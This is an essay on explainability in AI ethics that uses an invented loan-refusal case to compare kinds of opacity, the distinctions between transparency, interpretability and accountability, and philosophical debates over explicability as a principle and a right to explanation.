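# Explainability in AI ethics: what it means for AI to answer to human judgement

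## What it means to ask an AI system for an explanation

In AI ethics, explainability is the ability to give a particular audience reasons or causes for an AI system's output, or for a decision based on it, in a form that audience can understand. Governments, companies and professional bodies call for it in codes of ethics, and some legislatures require it by law. The demand arises because banks, courts, hospitals and employers use software to help make decisions that people used to make without it, and because even its engineers often cannot tell why it produced a given result.

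In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model computes a score of 20 from the details in her application. The lender requires 40, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

### Written rules and learned models

Suppose the lender's programmers had written the scoring rules by hand. One rule might subtract points for a missed payment, and another might add points for a steady job. Someone could then find out why the applicant got 20 by checking which rules applied to her. Early AI systems worked in roughly this way, by logical inference, and could supply a trace of their steps. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which describes a project at the US defence department's research agency, adds that even these systems fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself a sufficient explanation.

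Machine learning replaces the hand-written rules with a procedure for finding patterns in data. The lender collects the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its first predictions are worthless. The training procedure runs a record through the formula, compares the prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with record after record until the predictions stop improving. Nobody decides how much a missed payment should count. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that this is what makes the method powerful, because training can pick up subtle relationships that people overlook or cannot recognise.

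The lender's engineers can read every parameter in the finished model. Suppose one parameter is 0.37. It multiplies a quantity that already blends many of the applicant's details, and the product feeds into many further blends before a score comes out. So 0.37 is not the weight of missed payments or of anything else that has a name. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* makes this point about a medical prediction model from the AI company DeepMind: a person who could see all its parameters still could not infer the function that turns an input into an output. A patient engineer could redo the lender's arithmetic by hand and get 20 again, which would confirm the score without showing why it was 20 and not 45.

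Selbst and Barocas list four properties that affect whether a person can run a model in their head: whether the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, whether it always moves in the same direction, whether it ever jumps, and how many variables there are. They borrow an example from Winnie Taylor, who in 1980 described a real credit-scoring system. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points to those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those who had stayed up to about three and a half years. An applicant could not get back to 39 until she had lived there for seven and a half years. Anybody can read a table for one such variable, but nobody could keep track of hundreds that behave like this, with the effect of each depending on the others.

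A model of that sort is an opaque system, meaning that people can inspect its operations but still not see why it gave one output rather than another. The lender's model is an example.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque, and much of the later literature uses her distinction. It matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

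The simplest reason people can't get an explanation of an AI system is that the company or state agency behind it keeps its workings secret. The remedy is disclosure, which legislators can compel. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have consulted in sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning, and that only the owner's claim to a trade secret prevents this. But firms may want secrecy because they have invested heavily in a method or fear that applicants will learn to game it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) therefore treats secrecy as hard to remove and, in some cases, undesirable to remove.

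Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. Even if the lender published its code, most applicants could not read it. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, suggest better education in computing and independent experts who can advise the people affected. This kind of opacity depends on the user as much as on the system, since a statistician can understand code that an applicant cannot. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats this dependence on the user as underappreciated.

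Burrell's remaining kind of opacity persists even when the model is disclosed and the person examining it is an expert. It is a mismatch between the model's mathematics, which optimises over a great many dimensions at once, and what Burrell, as quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". The literature offers two remedies. Lepri and colleagues propose that institutions instead use a model that people can follow, even if it predicts less accurately. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes giving the system the ability to produce explanations. Replacing the model removes the mismatch, whereas adding explanations leaves it in place and supplies an account of the output that may not match what produced it.

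Not all machine learning systems have this mismatch, so *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* goes too far in calling it inherent to machine learning. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* observes that many decision-making systems use simpler learned models, such as decision trees (nested series of yes-or-no questions). Selbst and Barocas found in 2018 that US credit models appeared to be fairly simple, probably because the law required lenders to give reasons. So if the applicant faces an opaque model, that is partly because the lender chose one.

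Selbst and Barocas also add a difficulty to Burrell's list. A rule may be public, simple and easy to follow, and still make no sense to anyone. They call such rules nonintuitive. Taylor's points for length of residence come close to this. Anyone can see that a move last month earns more points than a move two years ago, but not why it should, and a clearer description of the rule will not supply the reason.

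### Five demands on one refusal

People who call for "explainable AI" may want any of several things, and the lender could supply some of them while withholding the rest.

A system is transparent when people can find out that it is in use, what data it takes, how its makers built it and how it works. The lender would meet the demand for transparency by telling applicants that a model scores them, listing the data it uses, and publishing the cut-off of 40 and the model's record of errors. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, note that there are no fixed rules about which information to disclose, since that depends on what the recipient is trying to judge. The applicant could read everything the lender disclosed and still not know why she scored 20.

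Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs, so it varies with the person. The lender's present model has very little, while an eight-line scoring sheet that a clerk could add up at the counter would have a great deal.

Explainability, unlike interpretability, concerns what someone can tell an audience, whatever the model is like inside. For example, a lender might try to explain a decision by writing to a loan applicant that her existing debts did the most to lower her score. The lender could write that letter about an interpretable model by reading the scoring sheet. With an opaque model, it would need a separate method to produce an explanation after the fact, called a post-hoc explanation, and the letter's accuracy would depend on that method.

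Accountability means that someone must answer to others for a decision and can face consequences for it. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks it into three conditions: a competent body can observe the conduct, can require the agent to justify it, and can impose consequences. In the lender's case, a manager would have to defend the refusal before an ombudsman with the power to see the records and overturn the decision. Without such a body, the applicant could receive a perfectly clear letter explaining the refusal and still have no way to hold anyone to account.

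Justifying a decision means giving reasons why it was right or permissible, which is different from explaining what caused it. Suppose the model marked the applicant down because of her postcode. The lender could explain her score fully and truthfully by reporting this, but that would leave open whether it may refuse people because of where they live. Conversely, if the applicant plainly could not have afforded the repayments, the refusal may have been justified even though nobody can explain her score of 20.

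### Four questions and four audiences

The applicant's "why?" is ambiguous too. At least four questions hide in it, and an honest answer to one can leave the others untouched.

| Question | What would answer it in the lender's case |
|---|---|
| How does the system work in general? | An account of how scores tend to vary with income, debts and the other inputs, across all applicants |
| Why did it give this output? | The details of this application that brought the score down to 20 |
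| Why did the institution decide as it did? | The lender's reasons for using a model at all, for training it to predict default, and for setting the cut-off at 40 |
| Was the decision right? | An argument, with evidence, that refusing this applicant was fair and lawful |

Analyzing the model cannot answer the question about the institution. Another lender might use the same model with a cut-off of 15, and the same applicant would get her loan. The reasons for choosing 40 are in meetings and memos, which is why Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected.

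Technical research has concentrated on the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes the field as trying to explain either how a trained model works in general or how it behaved in a particular case. Yet according to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most of this research treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified. A description of the model can be evidence for that assessment, but it is not enough on its own, because someone still has to supply a standard for what makes a decision right.

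The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. An affected person, such as the refused applicant, is likely to want to know whether the lender treated her fairly and what she could change before applying again. A professional user, such as the loan officer who sees the score, has to decide whether to follow it or overrule it in a particular case. An auditor looks for patterns across thousands of decisions, such as whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. Selbst and Barocas point out that a consumer who sees only her own outcome cannot tell whether this is happening. Developers want to know whether the system works as they intended and where it is likely to fail.

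One explanation will rarely suit all of them. Many techniques produce a simplified model that imitates the complex one over a limited range of cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such a model is useful to experts who know where it stops being accurate, but may mislead a lay person who takes it for a description of how the system works. An explanation that helps the lender's developers could therefore leave the applicant worse informed than before.

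### Where the demand came from

The demand for explanations is older than today's AI systems. In the United States, Congress began to regulate consumer credit files in 1970, and in 1974 it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. According to Selbst and Barocas, the regulation implementing the Act required creditors to say more than that an applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score. Legislators hoped that requiring reasons would discourage discrimination and teach consumers how to improve their credit standing.

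*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) traces the phrase "explainable AI" to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and finds that it became popular only after DARPA, the defence research agency, launched its programme in May 2017. DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Gunning and Aha report that the intended user was someone who depends on a system's recommendations in their work, such as an intelligence analyst. Credit law, by contrast, had protected credit applicants. Much of the later confusion about what explanations are for comes from this difference, since a tool that helps an analyst decide when to trust a system has no obvious use for someone who wants to contest a refusal.

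Many ethics codes took up the demand for explanation from about 2016. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016, and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. That figure overstates the agreement among the codes, because the study counted explainability, interpretability, disclosure and plain communication all as "transparency". The codes also varied widely in what they wanted organisations to reveal, such as source code, the use of data or the limits of the system. A lender could comply with several of them and still tell an applicant only her score.

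Whether she has a legitimate complaint depends on three questions. Does the lender owe her an explanation, and if so, what kind? Can anyone give her a true one when the model is opaque? And in demanding one, is she assuming that people control such systems, when they may not?

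## Explicability as a principle of AI ethics

Many codes of AI ethics make explanation a principle in its own right, alongside avoiding harm and treating people fairly. An influential version comes from AI4People, a European forum whose committee of 12 experts was chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee took six existing sets of principles, from bodies such as a House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE, and looked for a short list that would cover all 47 principles in them (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, *AI4People*, 2018).

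Floridi and colleagues found that four principles from medical ethics covered much of what the six documents contained. The principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979 and many doctors and ethicists still use, are beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), respect for autonomy (let people make their own decisions) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly). All six documents also included the idea that people should understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". Floridi and colleagues combined these into a fifth principle, explicability.

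Explicability combines intelligibility, an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" The refused loan applicant would want both answers, but the lender could give her one without the other, and using a single term for both can hide that one is missing.

### Why the other principles are supposed to need it

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, call explicability "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw" because they think people cannot follow the other four principles without it. To do good and avoid harm with an AI system, people must understand what good or harm it is doing. To keep their autonomy, they must choose which decisions to hand over to it, which requires knowing how it would act in their place. For justice, they must know whom to hold accountable when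 something goes badly wrong, so they must understand why it went wrong.

The argument is stronger for some of the four than for others. The lender could learn a good deal about the harm its model does by counting how often the model refuses each group of applicants, without explaining a single score. A manager deciding whether to hand loan decisions to the model could likewise judge it by its record on past applications. But an ombudsman could not learn from such counts whether bad data, careless training or a harsh cut-off led to a wrongful refusal. So the argument shows that people always need some knowledge of a system, but only sometimes need an explanation of a particular output.

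### How international bodies took it up

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its ethics guidelines, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. That same year the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI that includes a principle of "transparency and explainability". UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation with a principle of the same name in 2021. None of these texts is legally binding.

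This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Floridi was a member of the EU expert group, and Floridi and Cowls report that the group's guidelines influenced the OECD. They also acknowledge that their six original documents came from Western democracies or from initiatives with global scope, and that other regions and cultures had little or no representation in them.

The demand also became weaker as it spread. Floridi and colleagues wanted people to have access to a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in May 2024, organisations should provide plain information on the data, factors, processes "and/or logic" that led to an output, but only "where feasible and useful". A lender with an opaque model could say that providing this information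 isn't feasible. A separate clause without that limit says organisations should provide information that enables people to challenge outputs that adversely affect them. So a lender that cannot tell the applicant why she scored 20 should still give her information she can use to contest the refusal, though the OECD does not specify what information.

The EU expert group made a similar allowance by asking that decisions be explainable "to the extent possible". Where an opaque model makes that impossible, it suggested substitutes such as audits and open communication about what the system can do. The group also asked for transparency about business models, in a passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page from an EU research project. That would cover the lender's reasons for using a model at all.

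### Is it a principle at all?

In *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023) agree that explanations matter but deny that explainability is a principle. Following Beauchamp and Childress, they take a principle to be a general norm that supports other moral standards, such as avoiding harm. But the lender should explain its refusals for the sake of something else, such as detecting discrimination or preventing mistakes. Cortese and colleagues conclude that explainability is either knowledge people need to follow the four older principles, or a duty they can derive from those principles in a particular case.

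Suppose a hospital must choose between an accurate but opaque program for reading scans and a less accurate one that doctors can follow. If the opaque program would leave patients unable to give informed consent, Cortese and colleagues describe the conflict as one between beneficence and autonomy. On their account, explicability adds nothing as a fifth principle, although the case seems to support it because it looks like a conflict between beneficence and explicability.

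Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Explicability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, reached the same conclusion for one branch of medicine. They searched a medical database for white papers by associations of radiologists and analysed the seven that qualified. The associations wanted explicability to avoid harming patients, justify their judgements and build trust in AI. Ursin and colleagues argue that the duties to avoid harm and to obtain informed consent already cover these concerns. Seven papers from one specialty cannot establish this for AI in general. Cortese and colleagues base their broader claim on an analysis of what a principle is.

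Floridi himself once held a view close to theirs. In 2009 he and Matteo Turilli wrote that transparency is "not an ethical principle in itself but a proethical condition" for other principles, as quoted in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*.

Jonathan Adams defended explicability as a fifth principle for medicine in 2023. Adams thinks the critics are wrong to assume that a principle must be a norm of the most general kind. In the early form of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles were mid-level norms that people with different moral theories could all accept and that doctors could apply to cases. Adams argues that explicability fits this description, because every plausible moral theory would call it reckless for a doctor to use a tool that she knows she cannot understand. This claim is too strong as it stands, since doctors prescribe some drugs without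 anyone knowing how they work. Adams also cites as a precedent the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005, which tells people to look for ways to make the basic moral values support each other. The mutuality principle is about the other four principles and does not follow from any of them, and Adams thinks the same is true of explicability.

Adams then considers the objection that doctors often cannot explain their own hunches, so a principle of explicability seems either to condemn much of ordinary medicine or to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Adams replies that even when a doctor cannot state her reasons, other people can often find them in her training and in the norms of her profession. Adams thinks AI models have no comparable social background that people could consult. This reply is more convincing for routine practice than for the occasional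 hunch that departs from it.

The dispute makes little difference to the refused applicant, because both sides can say that the lender owes her an explanation. It could matter for an opaque system that does good and seems to threaten none of the four older principles. Cortese and colleagues give the example of a system that optimises traffic lights, and admit that it is hard to say whether its opacity would be an ethical reason to reject it. But much of the disagreement is about whether to call explicability a "principle", because Adams also ranks it below the other four and it is not clear that he would object to the traffic light system.

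### A duty that can give way

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes that explicability is a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds people unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, a promise to meet a friend gives way if someone needs to be driven to hospital. Cheon discusses only systems that assess people's abilities or character in ways that affect their lives, and gives spam filters as an example of a system that doesn't significantly affect anyone. The duty falls first on the developers, but also on the company that orders the system and on regulators.

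Cheon thinks the duty serves two groups for different reasons. The loan officer needs an explanation for the sake of her autonomy, because without one she has little basis for accepting or rejecting the model's recommendation. The applicant needs one so that her trust is warranted. Cheon borrows an account of trustworthiness from the philosopher Karen Jones, on which a trustworthy person is competent and also treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. Software cannot do the latter, so Cheon argues that the applicant trusts the whole arrangement of people, rules and software. She counts on it to treat her fairly, and nobody can tell whether the arrangement did so without knowing what her refusal was based on.

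Cheon grants that people can take a pill without knowing how it works if they know when to use it and tests have shown it to be safe and effective. But Cheon argues that a well-tested model can't always be treated the same way, because in some decisions the process matters as well as the result. This is convincing for loans, since refusing an applicant because of her race would be wrong even if she would have defaulted. It is less convincing for a tumour scan, where the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and the doctor might learn from test results when to rely on the software.

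Cheon allows explicability to be overridden by accuracy in medical diagnosis, by speed in an emergency, and by the privacy of job applicants. These exceptions need a limit, and Cheon's is that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept or consent to it. Cheon does not say how a lender would get acceptance or consent from every loan applicant.

### Robbins's objection: explain decisions, not machines

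Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects the principle altogether. Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful, for instance in teaching meteorologists something about the weather. His target is the claim that using AI without them is wrong. He takes the purpose of such a requirement to be human control, in the sense that the person using a system can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule its output. His first argument runs roughly as follows:

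1. People must explain a decision when it can cause serious harm.
2. Whether a decision can cause serious harm depends on the decision and its context, and not on who or what made it.
3. So the need for an explanation attaches to decisions, and not to the people or machines that make them.
4. A principle that AI must be explicable attaches the need to the machine, and would therefore rule out opaque systems even for harmless work that they do well.

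Robbins illustrates this with an example about his daughter. When she hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but when she suddenly starts to dance, he doesn't mind if she has none. It would be silly to conclude that children must be "explicable".

The loan refusal fits the argument well. It can change the course of someone's life, so the lender should explain it whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. A spam filter fits less well, because although deleting junk mail harms nobody, the filter may one day hide a job offer. Its maker cannot know which of its millions of decisions will matter, and so has to decide whether explanations are necessary for a whole type of use. Requiring explanations for some decisions also places a requirement on the system itself, because its developers must build it so that those decisions can be explained.

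When software diagnoses a brain tumour, Robbins thinks the doctor should be able to evaluate the reasons for the diagnosis. But he would not require an explanation from software that classifies moles from photographs, because labelling a mole malignant leads only to a biopsy, and dermatologists themselves find it difficult to say what a malignant mole looks like. This argument leaves out the opposite error. If the software labels a cancer harmless, the patient may never get a biopsy.

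Robbins makes a similar claim about a tool that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He says it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. Yet he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught. Cortese and colleagues raise the same difficulty about software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Other patients then wait longer, and without some understanding of the software it is hard to be sure it isn't delaying one group more than others. So people may need to investigate a system before they can call it low-risk.

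Robbins also acknowledges that these principles are probably not meant to cover every use of AI. Floridi and colleagues, for example, wrote of "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that once someone has specified which decisions need explanations, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. He may be right about its moral basis, since a loan officer owes applicants reasons too. But a lender with an opaque model cannot supply them as easily as a loan officer who follows a rulebook, which is a good reason for rules aimed at AI in particular.

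### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins's other argument would apply even to a principle restricted to serious decisions:

1. If a system makes a decision that needs an explanation, a person must be able to check that it relied on acceptable considerations.
2. She can check this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. If she knows that, programmers can write those considerations into a program as rules.
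4. If programmers can write the rules, there is no need for machine learning.

It follows that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that need explanations. Robbins gives the example of a loan application. If a model refused someone for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, a human reviewer would reject the decision. But a reviewer who knows that height and race are irrelevant, and that debt and income are relevant, could have had someone program a computer with the right factors from the start.

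This argument is too quick, because knowing which factors are relevant is different from knowing the rule for combining them. A lender may be sure that debt and income matter without knowing how many points each should carry, or whether a large debt matters less when income is high. Machine learning can estimate both from past loans. The lender could also train a simple model on approved factors alone and read its reasons directly from the scoring sheet. Robbins is mainly concerned with deep learning and does not consider this option.

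A list of acceptable factors is not always enough for the check either. Length of residence might well be on such a list, but a reviewer could reasonably ask why the points for it fell and then rose again in the scoring system that Winnie Taylor described.

The second premise fails in the case of the tumour scan. A radiologist can often recognise a tumour without being able to write down rules for finding one. Suppose the software supplies a heat map, which highlights the parts of the scan that contributed most to its diagnosis, and the map highlights a label printed in the corner. The radiologist can reject the diagnosis at once, because she can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones.

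A doctor may be unable to tell whether the reason for a diagnosis is good or bad. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. Researchers could test whether eye colour is a sign of the disease and, if so, add it to the rules. He concludes that people can learn from explanations of this kind, but that the explanations cannot justify the particular diagnosis. Christian Herzog argued in 2022 that the epistemic and ethical benefits of explicable AI in medicine belong together, since explanations help doctors talk to their patients and, over time, help medical science to progress. If he is right, a lack of explanations is also morally bad, because patients suffer when doctors understand a disease poorly. In 2025, Robbins distinguished between outputs that people can verify and outputs that they cannot.

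The catch hardly arises for the spam filter, because nobody needs to check its reasons. But the filter shows why people might want machine learning even when they know what they are looking for. Most people can recognise spam, but senders keep changing their wording, so any list of rules soon goes out of date.

Cheon objects to a different part of Robbins's case, his view that explanations are for the person using the system. Robbins argues that an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her would not know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Cheon replies that this shows only that an explanation may not be enough for her, not that she can do without one. Robbins himself notes that an explanation could help her contest an incorrect decision or change the outcome next time.

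His advice to decide first which decisions need explanations still holds after these replies, but it does not justify his ban on machine learning for those decisions. For example, a lender could use an opaque model only to select refusals for review. A loan officer would then decide each case on grounds she could state to the applicant, so the lender could explain the decision even though nobody could explain the model.

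### What a principle must specify

A lender told only that its AI must be "explicable" will not know what to do. It first needs to know which decisions the principle covers. "Socially significant" decisions plainly include loan refusals and exclude most spam filtering, but it is unclear whether they include the sorting of scans. A usable principle would list the types of use it covers or set a threshold of harm, and would count harm from missed cases as well as false alarms.

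The lender also needs to know what kind of explanation to give, because a true explanation can still be useless. Robbins cites a technical account in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses the move its search has visited most often. This doesn't explain what was good about the move. Similarly, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that her details resembled those of past defaulters. Robbins thinks people want to know the considerations behind a particular decision so that they can judge whether it was justified.

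*Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes asking for the justification directly. It distinguishes the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the act, and argues that AI explanations cannot supply the former, but that people can trust a model without them if it is justifiable. But the reasons that justify a decision can differ from the reasons that produced it. The lender might justify a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts when her postcode lowered her score.

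Finally, a principle must specify who should receive the explanation. Robbins would give it to the person using the system, the EU expert group to everyone directly or indirectly affected, and Cheon to both the people who decide and the people they decide about. The choice affects what counts as compliance, since a heat map may help a radiologist and mean nothing to her patient. One of the white papers that Ursin and colleagues examined, written on behalf of French radiologists, sets an unusually definite rule that physicians must not use an algorithm, even as a second opinion, if they cannot explain its result to the patient. A hospital could follow that rule but would still have to decide how much explanation is enough. The rule could also exclude the mole classifier that Robbins wants to allow, however accurate it was.

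## What a person affected by a decision is owed

Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults better than any loan officer, treats every group of applicants fairly, and would do both whether or not anyone explained it. An applicant who is refused a loan may still feel that the lender owes her an explanation. Several philosophers agree with her because they think it matters how an institution reaches its decisions, not only whether they are right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, calls these grounds procedural.

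### When people already have to explain themselves

Most of the time people don't have to explain their decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions for an exception in American law and custom. First, the decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker. An investor may well have to explain losing a client's money, but not losing her own. Second, someone must be able to use the explanation, for instance to claim compensation or prevent a repeat. Third, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake, such as a lender refusing an applicant without checking her credit report. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify requiring an explanation even when the grounds for suspicion are weak.

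Within these limits, the law varies a good deal in when it requires reasons. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors. A jury need not explain its verdict, partly because jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones. American couples once had to prove a wrong such as adultery to divorce, but now need not give a specific reason. If a badly designed product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable whatever its reasons for the design.

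Doshi-Velez and colleagues found more consistency in what an explanation has to contain. People want to know which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. The applicant might ask whether she would have got the loan with smaller debts, or why a neighbour with the same income got one. If the lender had kept a record of the case, its engineers could answer by varying the details of her application and seeing how the score changed, without describing the model's parameters.

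Under this condition, she needs grounds to suspect a mistake before she can demand an explanation, but she may be unable to get them without one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues soften the condition by counting general distrust of a decision-maker as grounds, at least where the decision-maker could gain by deciding badly. US credit law avoids the problem by requiring reasons for every refusal. A moral defence of that rule needs an argument that doesn't start from a suspected error.

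### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009 and began scoring teachers with a model called IMPACT. The city used the scores to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings.

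Josef K. and the teachers both lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan by them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The argument for a right to explanation goes roughly like this:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they are subject to powerful institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid.
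2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. When all this is true of an interest, people have a right to what protects it, so they have a right to explanations.

On Vredenburgh's account, to plan, the applicant would need to know the lender's rule and some general facts about how people come to satisfy it, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. To contest the refusal, she would need to know the rule and the main reasons for having it and applying it to her. These explanations are not quite the ones she asked for, and neither includes the detailed causal history of her score of 20.

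One might doubt the third premise, because evidence of unfairness is sometimes enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint although no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, whereas most people who learned that a low credit score had lost them a job would not know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure. They would need the employer's reasons to see that the decision was unfair.

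A harder objection to the fourth premise is that a simple explanation of a complicated model may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one too complicated to understand, and one tailored to each applicant too expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules at a high level and give people free access to experts who can help them use the descriptions. Caseworkers used to give this help to welfare claimants in Indiana. After the state automated its system, a claimant who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing.

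Vredenburgh also uses Robodebt, an Australian welfare system, to show that a general description can be enough. The system estimated claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent many mistaken debt notices to people with irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. But the averaging rule can be stated in a sentence, and the lender's model contains no such rule. A simplified imitation of the model could be right about most applicants and still be wrong about her.

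Vredenburgh accepts that this may happen with some systems. If the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. Rougher explanations would be enough for benefits such as jobs, where a single refusal matters less. Since Vredenburgh treats credit in the United States as an entitlement, the lender might have to give up its model.

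Other philosophers, such as Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is a general right to an explanation. They argue that in most cases it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of protecting people than some alternative. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Rarity alone doesn't seem enough to rule one out. The right to appeal a conviction also matters mostly in the minority of cases where the court was wrong, and defendants can't tell in advance whether they will need it. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is stronger where audits or a second review would catch the same mistakes.

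In 2026 Cordasco and Véliz objected to basing the right to an explanation on self-advocacy. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good choice as they go along. A company choosing its first head of research might be in this position. Lending looks less open-ended, because the lender knows it wants borrowers who repay, although it uses a model to predict which applicants will. Cordasco and Véliz still think institutions sometimes owe full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

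### Planning around an opaque system

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a government that selects its staff with GOV-1, a program whose only fault is its opacity. No group of people or machines would choose better candidates, the program is unbiased, rejected applicants can have another system consider their case, and the government answers for any errors. But nobody can tell how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government job therefore doesn't know whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme, or whether either is worth the time it would take from her friends.

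Vaassen starts from the idea that autonomous people can shape their lives according to their own plans. To plan for a life-changing decision, they must know what affects it. An opaque system hides this from them almost by definition, so using one for such decisions undermines their autonomy, however accurate and fair the system is.

The student needs this information years before she applies, so a letter explaining her rejection would come too late. Vaassen would want her to know if GOV-1 almost never accepts people without a degree, but would ignore a factor that raises the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02%.

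But people who know what a system rewards can exploit it. If GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, students would join for that reason alone, and membership would become a worse sign of skill. In the credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who knew about the points for length of residence would do best to apply within six months of moving house, which would not make her any more likely to repay. Vaassen concedes this and claims only that autonomy is one value to weigh against others.

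Vredenburgh has a better answer to this worry, which is to tell people what helps borrowers repay, not which proxies the lender uses. But if the model relies heavily on proxies, an applicant could follow this advice faithfully and still score 20.

### Answering to the people affected

Suppose the applicant has decided never to borrow again and does not want to appeal. An explanation would then do little for her plans, so arguments based on self-advocacy or autonomy give the lender less reason to provide one. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) offers an argument for explaining the decision that does not depend on how she would use the explanation.

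Coeckelbergh holds that being responsible for a decision includes being answerable to the people it affects, who may reasonably ask why it was made. He assumes that only human beings can be responsible, so the people who develop and use an AI system must answer for its decisions, and they can do so only if they understand the system well enough to give reasons. A banker who refuses credit on a program's advice, without being able to say why it gave that advice, fails in her responsibility because she does not fully know what she is doing and cannot answer the applicant. If the affected person is unable to ask for reasons, others may ask on that person's behalf.

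On this view, a person has to give the answer, and a program's explanation can only help them give it. An automatic letter listing the factors that lowered a loan applicant's score would presumably not be enough unless somebody at the lender was willing to take responsibility for it.

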